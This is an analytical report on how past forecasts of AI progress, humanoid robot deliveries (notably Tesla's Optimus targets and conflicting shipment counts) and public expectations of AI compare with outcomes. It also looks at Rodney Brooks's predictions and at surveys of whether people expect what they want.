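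Forecasts for 2026 show a similar mix. Around the start of the year, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index with 154 points, one forecast put the top score at 169 by the end of the year, roughly in line with the existing trend of 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gave OpenAI's new model a score of 167, so the trend predicted progress well.

There is much less evidence that forecasters expect economic effects too soon, and some of it suggests the opposite. AI company revenue in 2025 was almost double the median forecast. Epoch AI considered whether respondents had misunderstood "annualized" or been misled by a starting figure that was several months old, but neither explained the error. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it, as the more optimistic respondents expected revenue to do, would have given only $19.2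 billion.

Revenue may have exceeded forecasts again in 2026. The forecast of 169 points also predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and other leading AI companies would be $110 billion in December. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. If both reports are right, those two companies together had passed the figure forecast for December about three months early.

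The clearest overestimate in the AI Digest survey was of public concern about AI. Some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to raise it sharply, but it hardly changed. The XPT's climate forecasts were also far too optimistic about how fast industries would build new equipment. This may be a better guide to AI that needs factories and machines than to AI sold as software. AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but the steps in a scenario depend on each other, so it is closer to one forecast than to many.

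All of these claims rest on less evidence than the number of questions suggests. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they measure the same underlying ability. If the errors on *n* questions all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is only as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or about 1.7. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 1.2. The claim about slow benchmark forecasts therefore rests on perhaps a handful of separate surprises, two of which (MATH and MMLU) appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the XPT. The claim about economic effects has only one measured quantity behind it, revenue, and that contradicts it.

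### Benchmarks as a stand-in for useful AI

Most people who ask when AI will arrive care about jobs, medicine or danger, which benchmark scores don't measure directly. RE-Bench was meant to measure progress towards automating AI research, but a system could beat human experts on it and still be unable to do their jobs. Its seven problems give quick, clear feedback, and few involve doing several things at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and goals that change along the way.

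Forecasters who expect AGI at very different times may agree about benchmarks. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree mostly about how much closer benchmark gains bring AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than people who expected them by then, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. One year's benchmark scores therefore barely helped to decide between short and long timelines.

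People can disagree about what even a simple score represents. Shortly after Steinhardt's 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code it had written scored 84.3% on MATH. Some readers thought this should count towards later questions, because people care about whether AI can solve the problem by any means. Others pointed out that many mathematics contests ban calculators, since a short program can try a thousand answers and find the right one without insight.

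AI companies' revenue is closer to what people care about, because customers pay only for what they expect to be useful. But a customer can spend a lot on AI without becoming more productive. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition of a general AI system too strict because it requires robotic skills, which lag behind, and too loose because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs or have new scientific ideas.

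## Humanoid robots: targets and market forecasts against deliveries

Humanoid robots are easy to count, but the number sold does not measure how much useful work they do. Company leaders have often promised useful robots too early, while some recent market forecasts of unit sales look too low.

### Household robots promised for 2010 and 2020

In a 1999 article in *Scientific American*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that by 2010 there would be person-sized robots with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard. They would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He expected robots to reach the level of a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a human around 2040. By 2010 many homes had robot vacuum cleaners, but these were low discs that did one chore, and nobody was selling a person-sized robot that could do the others.

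In 2007 the press reported that South Korea's information ministry expected every household in the country to have a robot sometime between 2015 and 2020. That did not happen, even counting robot vacuum cleaners.

Rodney Brooks began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reproduces a slide he used in 1998 talks to make the case for them, and remarks that today's humanoid companies use much the same sales pitch. His later company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories between 2012 and 2018. One Sawyer in Oregon had run for 35,236 hours when its owner shut it down in late 2025.

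These robots had arms and an upper body but no legs, so whether humanoid robots were already working in factories by 2018 depends on the definition. Brooks expects the definition to loosen further as companies build robots with wheels, grippers instead of hands, and perhaps a third arm, and still call them humanoid. A forecast made today could then be counted as correct even if the robots differ from what the forecaster had in mind.

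### Four things a forecast can mean

When someone predicts that humanoid robots will "arrive" by a certain year, they may mean any of four things:

- A robot performs a task in a demonstration.
- A company ships robots to customers.
- Robots do paid work without a person steering them from a distance, which is known as teleoperation.
- Robots do that work more cheaply than a person would.

A demonstration is the weakest evidence, because viewers often can't tell whether a person is controlling the robot. *Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* (Morris, 2024) describes a video that Elon Musk posted of Tesla's robot folding laundry. Close observers noticed that a person just outside the frame was operating it.

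Bank of America forecast 18,000 humanoid shipments in 2025, and the market research firm IDC counted almost exactly that many. Companies had already demonstrated such robots, so the forecast was right if it meant only that humanoids would be demonstrated and shipped. Anyone who took it to mean 18,000 new workers, or machines cheaper than workers, would still have been badly wrong. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's finding that about 84% of the robots shipped in 2025 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, though some of these earned money by performing at events.

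The fourth meaning depends on more than the price of the robot. Let *P* be the price, *H* the hours the robot works over its lifetime, and *m* the hourly cost of power and repairs. Let *s* be the share of a remote operator's time that each robot needs, *w* the hourly wage, and *v* the robot's speed compared with a person's. The cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour is

cost = (*P*/*H* + *m* + *s* × *w*) / *v*

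Suppose a $30,000 robot lasts 6,000 hours, costs $3 an hour to run, works at half a person's speed, and shares one operator with another robot. If the operator and the worker it replaces both earn $20 an hour, the robot costs (5 + 3 + 10)/0.5 = $36 for the work a person does in an hour, almost twice the worker's wage. The cost would still be $26 if the manufacturer gave the robot away. Without the operator, the full-price robot would cost $16, less than the worker. These figures are invented, but they show why falling prices alone would not make a slow, supervised robot worth buying.

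### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in 2021 and has set many targets for it since.

| Date of target | Target | Outcome by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Met |
| April 2024 | Robots working in Tesla factories by the end of 2024, and deliveries to other companies from 2025 | Missed, except for some basic tasks |
| July 2024 | "Genuinely useful" robots for Tesla's own use in 2025 and, hopefully, high production for other companies in 2026 | First part missed, second very unlikely |
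| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025, with several thousand doing useful things by the end of the year | Missed |
| July 2025 | Production of the third version from early 2026, and a million robots a year in less than five years | Production started in October 2026; the rest is open |
| January 2026 | Production starts before the end of 2026 | Met |
| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 | Open |

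The targets for useful work have been the least accurate. In April 2024 Musk expected Optimus robots to be doing useful work within about eight months, and in January 2025 he again expected it within the year. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) quotes him telling investors in January 2026, "It's not in usage in our factories in a material way." He said the robots had done some basic tasks and were there mainly to learn. His admission was slightly weaker than the headline suggests, but Tesla was still far from having several thousand useful robots.

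Tesla also missed its 2025 production target, although nobody outside the company knows by how much. Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025) cites a report by The Information that Tesla had aimed to build 5,000 robots that year and had built only hundreds by the summer. Electrek's *Elon Musk’s top 5 Tesla predictions for 2025 that didn’t happen* found no evidence of even hundreds. Musk gave no number when the question came up on an investor call.

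Tesla started producing Optimus in 2026, as it had said in January that it would. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the first robots will go to an internal programme that collects training data, and that Tesla has not confirmed a date for selling them to outside customers. Tesla has therefore not yet met its targets for sales or useful work.

Musk wants Tesla to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). In July 2025 his deadline for reaching that rate was mid-2030, so he has brought it forward by about two and a half years, even though production started later than he said it would. He also warned that output would grow slowly at first.

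These targets all concern one robot and mostly come from Musk, so the misses are not independent. They are still informative because he was forecasting his own company's work only months ahead, knew more about it than any outsider, and had some control over the result. However, the targets may not be what he privately expected.

### Other companies' plans

Agility Robotics said in 2023 that its new factory in Oregon would build hundreds of its Digit robots in the first year and could eventually build more than 10,000 a year. In early 2025 Brett Adcock, the chief executive of the American company Figure, saw a path to 100,000 robots over four years. Neither company is close to those numbers. IDC estimated that each shipped tens of robots in 2025 (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*).

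Figure aims to ship 100,000 robots by 2029. Its shipments were still in the tens in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*, a Turkish news report. Even at 100 robots every six months, shipping 100,000 would take 500 years, so Figure would have to increase its shipments enormously to meet the target.

While some companies have had to lower their targets, the Chinese company UBTECH raised its 2026 guidance for one line of robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000 (Counterpoint Research, 2026). But it delivered only about a thousand humanoid robots of all kinds in the first half of the year, so it has to ship around 4,000 in the second half to meet its target.

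Some leaders of robotics companies are openly cautious. Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* story from December 2025 in which Agility's chief technology officer said the company was still working out how to make a humanoid robot that does useful work. The head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoid robots to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer from the 1990s. Musk's targets are therefore a poor guide to what the whole industry expects.

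### Why the shipment counts differ

Several research firms count humanoid robots, and their totals differ widely. The figures for 2025 come from IDC, Counterpoint Research (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*) and Omdia (reported in Ngo, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, 2026). For the first half of 2026, there is a count by Smart Analytics Global (reported in WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026) and a claim by a Chinese industry alliance.

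| Source of the count | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | About 18,000 shipped | Nearly 25,000 shipped |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 installed | Over 22,000 shipped |
| Omdia | About 13,000 shipped | No figure |
| Smart Analytics Global | No figure | 19,100 shipped |
| Chinese industry alliance | No figure | Over 30,000 shipped by Chinese companies alone |

Bank of America's forecast of 18,000 humanoid robot shipments was almost exactly right by IDC's count but 38% too high by Omdia's. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) says that nobody knows exactly how many robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026, and that only the rapid growth is certain.

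The totals differ partly because firms define humanoid robots differently. IDC includes "semi-human" designs, which typically have a torso, a head and two arms, and some of which move on wheels. Robots with two legs brought in 66% of the revenue in its 2025 count, so a firm that counted only these would get a much lower total.

Another reason is what the firms count as a delivery. Counterpoint counted installations in 2025 and ranked Tesla among the top five companies. IDC described Tesla's robots as still in internal testing, and Omdia estimated a few hundred at most (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint may have included robots that Tesla installed in its own buildings, which a count of sales would leave out.

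But the firms also disagree about how many robots individual companies shipped. The table shows their estimates for the first half of 2026, with the last row calculated from the totals.

| | IDC | Counterpoint | Smart Analytics Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agibot (Shanghai) | 8,600 | 9,700 | 8,400 |
| Unitree (Hangzhou) | 5,000 | Over 7,000 | 5,900 |
| All other companies | About 11,400 | About 5,300 | About 4,800 |

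IDC counts fewer robots from the two leaders than Counterpoint does, but its total is higher because it counts more than twice as many from other companies. IDC's own figures are also hard to reconcile. The ten companies in the Turkish report shipped about 17,300 robots in total, with Figure last at "tens". If those were the ten largest sellers, the other 7,500 or so robots would have to come from at least 75 companies that each shipped fewer than 100. More likely, the list leaves out some larger sellers.

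The firms also differ on how buyers use the robots. Counterpoint found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and producing training data, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. IDC put the share going to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres at 69%. Smart Analytics Global classed more than 70% as "industrial and commercial". That category could include robots rented out for entertainment, so the figure may be consistent with the other two, but it does not measure the share of robots doing factory work.

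### Market forecasts and their revisions

Analysts' recent forecasts of shipments have been too low more often than too high. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Morgan Stanley expected about 28,000 humanoid sales in China that year. According to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), IDC counted more than 19,000 there in the first six months. If that count is right, the year's total will exceed the forecast even if sales fall by half in the remaining six months.

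Counterpoint's early forecast for 2027 looks too low on sales and too high on industrial use. It expected the total number of robots installed to pass 100,000 by 2027. With 16,000 installed in 2025 and the more than 50,000 shipments Counterpoint now expects for 2026, reaching that total would take only about 34,000 more in 2027, fewer than in 2026. Counterpoint also expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of the robots installed in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics took 18% in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to rise about fourfold, though the categories may not match exactly.

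Forecasts for later years have risen. In April 2026 IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted more than 510,000 shipments a year by 2030, and by late September IDC had raised this to more than 750,000. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million by 2030, while Omdia thinks shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s. Large banks have also raised their forecasts. In 2024 Goldman Sachs increased its estimate of the humanoid market in 2035 from $6 billion to $38 billion.

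The forecast of 750,000 shipments in 2030, up from 18,000 in 2025, requires growth of about 111% a year for five years. For comparison, Brooks cites another complex technology, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches have grown by 38% a year for eight years, a rate he calls very high. Humanoid robots start from a much smaller base, and IDC's count rose by 432% in the year to mid-2026, so the forecast is not impossible. But it depends on buyers finding uses for far more robots than laboratories and stage shows can absorb.

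Even IDC's forecast is modest compared with some company claims. Brooks mentions a chief executive who said humanoid robots would be in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. If shipments grew steadily to IDC's figure for 2030, companies would ship about 1.4 million worldwide from 2025 through 2030, including those bought by factories and universities.

The largest numbers are estimates of potential spending, not forecasts of sales. RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, projects a "total addressable market" of $9 trillion by 2050, according to Ngo. This is what buyers might spend if the robots reached every customer they could serve. Actual sales could be a tenth of that without contradicting the projection, so nobody will be able to properly score its accuracy.

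The average price of humanoid robots also doesn't show whether a robot able to do a particular job is getting cheaper. Koetsier reports that the average fell from about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026. But IDC's revenue figure of $440 million for all of 2025 works out at about $24,000 per robot, so the average in early 2026 was higher than for 2025 as a whole. This is probably because the mix of robots sold changed, since small models for schools and shows cost much less than full-size ones.

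Sceptics have also made forecasts that failed. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would decline as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. Instead, investment roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* attributes the error to confusing whether the robots would work commercially with whether investors would keep funding the attempt. The team still thinks its doubts about the product may prove right. Shipment figures can be misread in the same way, because investors and governments can pay for thousands of robots before the robots are useful.

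### How Rodney Brooks's predictions fared

On 1 January 2018, Brooks, one of the best-known sceptics of humanoid robots, published a long list of dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and spaceflight. He has graded it every year since. In most of the predictions, he says that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Those most relevant to humanoid robots are below, with his assessment from January 2026.

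| Robot ability | Prediction in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Very slow progress on hands with fingers; suction grippers much better |
| Moving around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030 | No demonstration yet |
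| Physical help for the elderly with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | Only demonstrations of single tasks |
| Carrying a package from a vehicle into a house | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No demonstration; he now expects none in use this decade |

None of these predictions has failed, and Brooks says his list as a whole has "held up pretty well". But "no earlier than" predictions are hard to get wrong in a field where things tend to come late. A prediction of "no earlier than 2030", for example, is right whether the robot arrives in 2031, in 2090 or never. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so his predictions have no Brier score.

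He admits he was a little too optimistic overall and had expected more progress on many of the robot abilities. He was also too optimistic about electric cars and about a conversational program that remembers long-term context, which he had expected to be in use by 2025. He did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch the Falcon 9. He had expected some new "big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027 but had no idea it would be large language models.

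Brooks generously counts that last prediction as correct. It was right about the excitement but arguably wrong about the technology, because he had predicted something "beyond deep learning" and large language models are a form of deep learning, as his own account of how they work makes clear.

A stricter judge might also give him a clear miss on driverless taxis. He predicted that no US city would have a service that let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He did not mark the prediction as wrong, because remote staff sometimes help the cars and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants. His objection about remote help is reasonable, and he applies the same standard to humanoid robots. But his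 2018 prediction did not specify how much remote help would disqualify a service, and he was judging his own forecast.

Brooks and Musk have both expected too much of robots, though Musk's error was far larger. Wishful thinking could still be a cause, because Brooks, though sceptical, doesn't want robots to fail. He has built them for decades, runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, and writes that the lack of progress will harm old people who need care. He is sceptical of the dates and the human shape, so we can learn little from his record about people who dislike robots.

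In 2025 Brooks added a prediction that, in the decade to 2036, the dexterity of robots in real use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands", and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. The second part is easier to judge, since regulators will either allow such robots to work beside people or not. "Pathetic" has no agreed test, and Brooks accepts that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic.

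### Why robots may be harder to forecast than software

The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates that were too early for robots folding laundry and too late for language models writing code. Two kinds of task are too few to establish a general rule, but there are good reasons why a forecaster might overestimate progress in robotics and underestimate progress in software.

A company can copy software almost for free, but it has to build every robot. Tesla has described Optimus as its hardest product to scale up, partly because humanoid parts have no established supply chain. In 2025 it reportedly had a stockpile of robot bodies without hands or forearms because it could not make those parts fast enough. A forecaster who looked only at how well the prototype moved would have missed these production problems.

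Reliability is another obstacle, and a short demonstration would not reveal it. Musk has called it a major one for Optimus. Small error rates add up over a long task. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and a job has 100 steps, it will finish the whole job without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A program that makes a mistake can often try again with little harm done, but a robot may have already dropped a plate. Its parts also wear out. Brooks says a humanoid has around 80 joints. If each joint lasted 20,000 hours on average and failures came at random, one of them would fail about every 250 hours.

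Safety rules, too, can delay a robot that works well. Industrial robots must have a stop button that cuts the power to the motors. If someone presses it on a robot balancing on two legs, the robot may fall on a person nearby. Brooks's company solved a simpler version of this problem for its Baxter and Sawyer robots with a circuit that braked their arms when the power went off, but he says nobody has invented an equivalent for a walking robot. Companies can reduce the danger by making their robots lighter, but a light robot can't carry much or help an old person out of bed, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a humanoid at home.

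Training data may be the most important difference. Developers trained language models on an enormous amount of existing text. There is no comparable record of how hard to grip a cup or how much a door resists a push, so companies have to collect one. Tesla's first production robots are meant to collect this data, and doing so is one of the main uses for humanoid robots in China. Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data and that their training methods ignore the forces on a robot's body. Counterpoint is more hopeful, and expects models that predict the physical results of an action to help robots handle new situations after seeing few or no examples.

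This disagreement affects which past record a forecaster should rely on. If robots mainly lack data, their progress could speed up as suddenly as language models' did, and long timelines could be too cautious. If they also need better hands, motors and safety systems, self-driving cars are probably a closer comparison. Brooks collected 20 predictions about those cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He chose the examples and applied his strict rule about remote help, so the true record may be somewhat better. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers, but the service started later than many executives promised, and the cars still need human help when they get stuck.

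## Public surveys: what people predicted and whether they expect what they want

Several surveys have asked the public what they expect from AI. A few have also asked whether people would welcome it, so we can compare their hopes with their forecasts directly. The surveys are mostly about AI in general, with robots as a side topic.

### When Americans and Swedes expected human-level AI

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report for the research centre GovAI, defines HLMI as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. These tasks include answering subtle common-sense questions like those a travel agent deals with, and exclude work that law or custom reserves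 for people.

| By | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 54% | 54% |
| 2038 | 70% | 70% |
| 2068 | 88% | 80% |

Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers into one curve, using the same averaging method as AI Impacts. The curve reached 50% in 2026. With less than three months of that year left, machines do not meet the definition. Economically relevant tasks include cleaning, nursing, building and repair, and robots still do very little of that work as well as the median worker.

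If an event hasn't happened by the date a forecast gave it a 50% chance, that single miss is only weak evidence against the forecast. The forecasts for 2028 are still open, and they are so close to even that we will learn little from either outcome. An answer of 54% will get a Brier score of 0.21 if HLMI arrives by then and 0.29 if it doesn't.

The median answers are also oddly spread over time. They imply a 54% chance that HLMI would arrive in the first ten years, a 16% chance in the next ten and an 18% chance in the thirty after that. Someone who held all three median views would think that if HLMI had not arrived by 2028, it had only a 35% chance (16/46) of arriving in the following decade. That could make sense if a delay would show that the problem was harder than it looked. But the same pattern would appear if many respondents had no firm view, chose a number near the middle of the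 scale for the first date, and raised it for the later ones. In that case, the 2026 date is weak evidence of what Americans believed.

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a much later date, 2061, but for a stricter definition. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the definition explained such a large gap, partly because a 2017 pilot survey had produced similar results with different wording. Respondents in the pilot gave a median chance of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037. However, the pilot asked about AI with the intelligence of an average human being, which is also easier to achieve than the researchers' standard, so it doesn't rule out the definition as the explanation. The question format can't explain the gap, because Zhang and Dafoe named the years and asked for probabilities. Among researchers, that format produces later dates than asking for the year when a given probability is reached.

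GovAI also cites a 2018 study by Toby Walsh, in which the median AI expert gave 2061 as the 50% date and the median non-expert gave 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in AI than most people. Researchers' forecasts have since moved closer to the non-experts', with a 50% date of 2042 in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. The 22-year gap in Walsh's study is therefore poor evidence that the public was naive.

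Respondents to a more recent survey in Sweden were much more doubtful. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 answered between June and October 2024. The researchers asked whether AI would ever lead to each of six outcomes and, if so, when.

| Outcome | Expect it at some point | Expect it within ten years |
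|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 57% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 41% | 28% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40% | 20% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 39% | 28% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 34% | 10% |
| Computers or robots that can do all jobs as well as people | 28% | 13% |

Only 13% of Swedes expected machines to match people at all jobs within ten years, while the median American had given high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 54% chance over the same period. We can't tell from these figures whether Swedes doubt AI more than Americans do, because the surveys asked different questions. The Swedish survey asked for a yes or no, so if everyone thought the chance was 40%, nobody would say yes. It also asked about jobs, and AI researchers expect machines to take over all occupations decades later than they expect machines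 to manage every task. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that this wording made their Swedish respondents more sceptical.

Some of the Swedish answers are hard to reconcile. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job, although a machine able to escape all human control could presumably also do jobs such as accounting. Some respondents may have been thinking of jobs that need a human body or presence.

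### How the public's forecasts differ from those of AI experts

Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* (2025) compares American adults' forecasts with those of AI experts. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) reports that Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts in 2024.

| Expectation for the next 20 years | Public | AI experts |
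|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 17% | 56% |
| AI is very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| Fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Fewer jobs for teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% |

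None of the questions in the first four rows is about what people want to happen, so the answers don't establish that hopes and fears shape forecasts, though they fit that pattern. Most experts think AI will be good for the country, and they expect higher productivity. The public is gloomier and expects job losses and harm. But "AI will have a positive effect" is itself a forecast, and someone who has concluded that AI will destroy jobs will expect a bad effect, whatever they had hoped for.

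The forecasts for particular occupations do not fit the pattern. Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, and they were also more pessimistic about lawyers. If enthusiasm made experts play down bad news, it should have done so here too. They may have known more about self-driving vehicles and about how well language models handle legal text. The public's answers on jobs are also hard to reconcile. While 64% expected fewer jobs overall, only 33% expected fewer for truck drivers, one of the occupations most often discussed in connection with automation, and another 21% were unsure.

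Among adults, 40% thought AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts said this was unlikely. As in 2018, Americans expected more capable machines than experts did, but expected less good to come of them. These forecasts are for the mid-2040s, so we can't yet say which group is more accurate.

### Robots will take jobs, but not mine

In July 2026 Semafor reported on a survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the pollster YouGov, which found that Americans expect robots to start taking other people's jobs within five years, but not their own. Semafor gave no percentages, but two German surveys that found the same pattern for AI did.

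Philipp Brauner and others at RWTH Aachen University ran both surveys. *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2023) asked 122 people to rate 38 statements about AI on how likely each was to come true and how good that would be. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used 71 statements about the next ten years and a sample of 1,100 people that resembled the German population. Both studies converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which 0 is neutral. A likelihood of +26 means that people leaned slightly towards "will happen", not that they saw a 26% chance.

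| Statement about AI | Survey | Likelihood | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys more jobs than it creates | 2023 | +26 | −65 |
| Threatens my professional future | 2023 | −45 | −47 |
| Destroys many jobs | 2024 | +46 | −34 |
| Threatens my professional future | 2024 | −18 | −28 |

Workers can reasonably expect AI to eliminate many jobs but not their own, so holding both views is not necessarily wishful thinking. If everyone knew that AI would eliminate 20% of jobs, every worker could correctly say that AI will destroy many jobs and that their own will probably survive, even though some of them would lose theirs.

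Finding a bias would require numerical estimates. In a representative sample of workers, the average chance people give of losing their own job should equal the share of all jobs they expect to disappear. If people thought 20% of jobs would go but put their own risk at 5% on average, at least one of those estimates would be wrong. Even then, they might be right about their own jobs and too pessimistic about everyone else's, which would be due to a lack of knowledge rather than hope. A nurse, for example, knows which parts of nursing a machine would struggle with but may know very little about an accountant's work.

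The German surveys did not collect such numbers, and not all respondents had jobs. In the 2024 sample, 22.5% were retired and 7.8% were unemployed. The median age was 51, so some of the others will probably retire within ten years. These people could sensibly say that AI does not threaten their professional future.

The value ratings are another problem for the wishful explanation. In both surveys, people rated general job losses as worse than a threat to their own career, yet they thought the general losses were more likely. If people simply refused to believe in whatever they disliked most, they should have thought the general losses were less likely. The ratings may be misleading, though, because people who feel safe may give a mild rating to a danger they don't take seriously. The 2023 study suggested that its respondents might have had good qualifications or might have overestimated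 their value to employers, but it could not establish which.

People may also find it easier to imagine robots in somebody else's workplace because they rarely see them. Steve Weber, a partner at Breakwater, told Semafor that robotics still feels a little remote to people despite their anxiety about jobs. Most respondents were comfortable with robots in grocery stockrooms and loading docks, where customers would not see them, but only 39% were comfortable with them at the self-checkout.

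### Correlations across scenarios and across people

Brauner's team asked the same people how likely each scenario was and how much they would welcome it, so their studies test more directly whether people expect what they want. But there is more than one way to calculate the correlation, and the results can conflict.

Suppose enthusiasts and sceptics each rate two scenarios, A and B, from 1 to 5.

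| | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of B | Liking of A | Liking of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sceptics | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |

People think scenario A is more likely than scenario B but like it less, so the link between likelihood and liking is negative across scenarios. The link is positive across people, because enthusiasts give higher average ratings for both likelihood and liking (4 and 4) than sceptics do (3 and 2). The comparison across scenarios shows whether people expect the scenarios they welcome, while the comparison across people shows whether those who like AI more also expect more from it.

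Neither is a clean test of desirability bias. Scenarios differ in how plausible they really are. People expect criminals to misuse AI because criminals already do, and disliking it doesn't change that. People also differ in how much they know and in how optimistic they are about everything. To remove both problems, we can split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + person's general tendency + scenario's general standing + remainder

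We can do this separately for likelihood and liking, then compare the remainders to see whether a person who likes a scenario unusually much, given their general attitude and the scenario's popularity, also thinks it unusually likely.

In the table above, all the remainders are zero, so the example shows no link of this third kind. This link can also exist when the first two comparisons show nothing. For example, Anna might love the idea of self-driving cars and hate the idea of AI doctors. She rates the cars 5 for likelihood and 5 for liking, and the doctors 3 and 1. Ben's ratings are the other way round. Each of them rates the scenario they prefer as more likely, but both scenarios average 4 for likelihood and 3 for liking, and so do both people.

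### What the German studies found

Brauner's team tested the link across scenarios and across people. For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues gave the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts, who are the experts in the last row below. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026.

| Group | Compared across | Correlation of likelihood and value | 95% interval |
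|---|---|---|---|
| 122 Germans (2023) | 38 statements | .22 | −.11 to .50 |
| 122 Germans (2023) | People | −.07 | −.24 to .11 |
| 1,100 Germans (2024) | 71 statements | .05 | −.18 to .28 |
| 1,100 Germans (2024) | People | .04 | −.02 to .10 |
| 119 AI experts | People | .39 | .23 to .54 |

The first three intervals follow from the standard formula for samples of that size. Only the experts' correlation is statistically significant.

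Across statements, the German public was not noticeably more likely to expect what it liked. In the larger survey, the two statements people thought most likely were that AI will drive cars independently (+69), about which they were roughly neutral (+4), and that criminals will misuse it (+68), which they strongly disliked (−66). In the published averages, people leaned towards expecting 11 of the 16 statements they rated positively (69%) and 32 of the 55 they rated negatively (58%).

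These results rule out a strong link across statements but not a modest one, because even 71 statements make a small sample. Brauner and colleagues also warn that their selection of statements may have produced spurious results through Berkson's paradox, which can arise when the way items enter a sample depends on the things being compared. For example, suppose researchers drop every scenario that seems neither likely nor attractive. All the unlikely scenarios that remain will be attractive, which creates a negative link between likelihood and attractiveness. That could hide a positive link in the full range of things AI might do.

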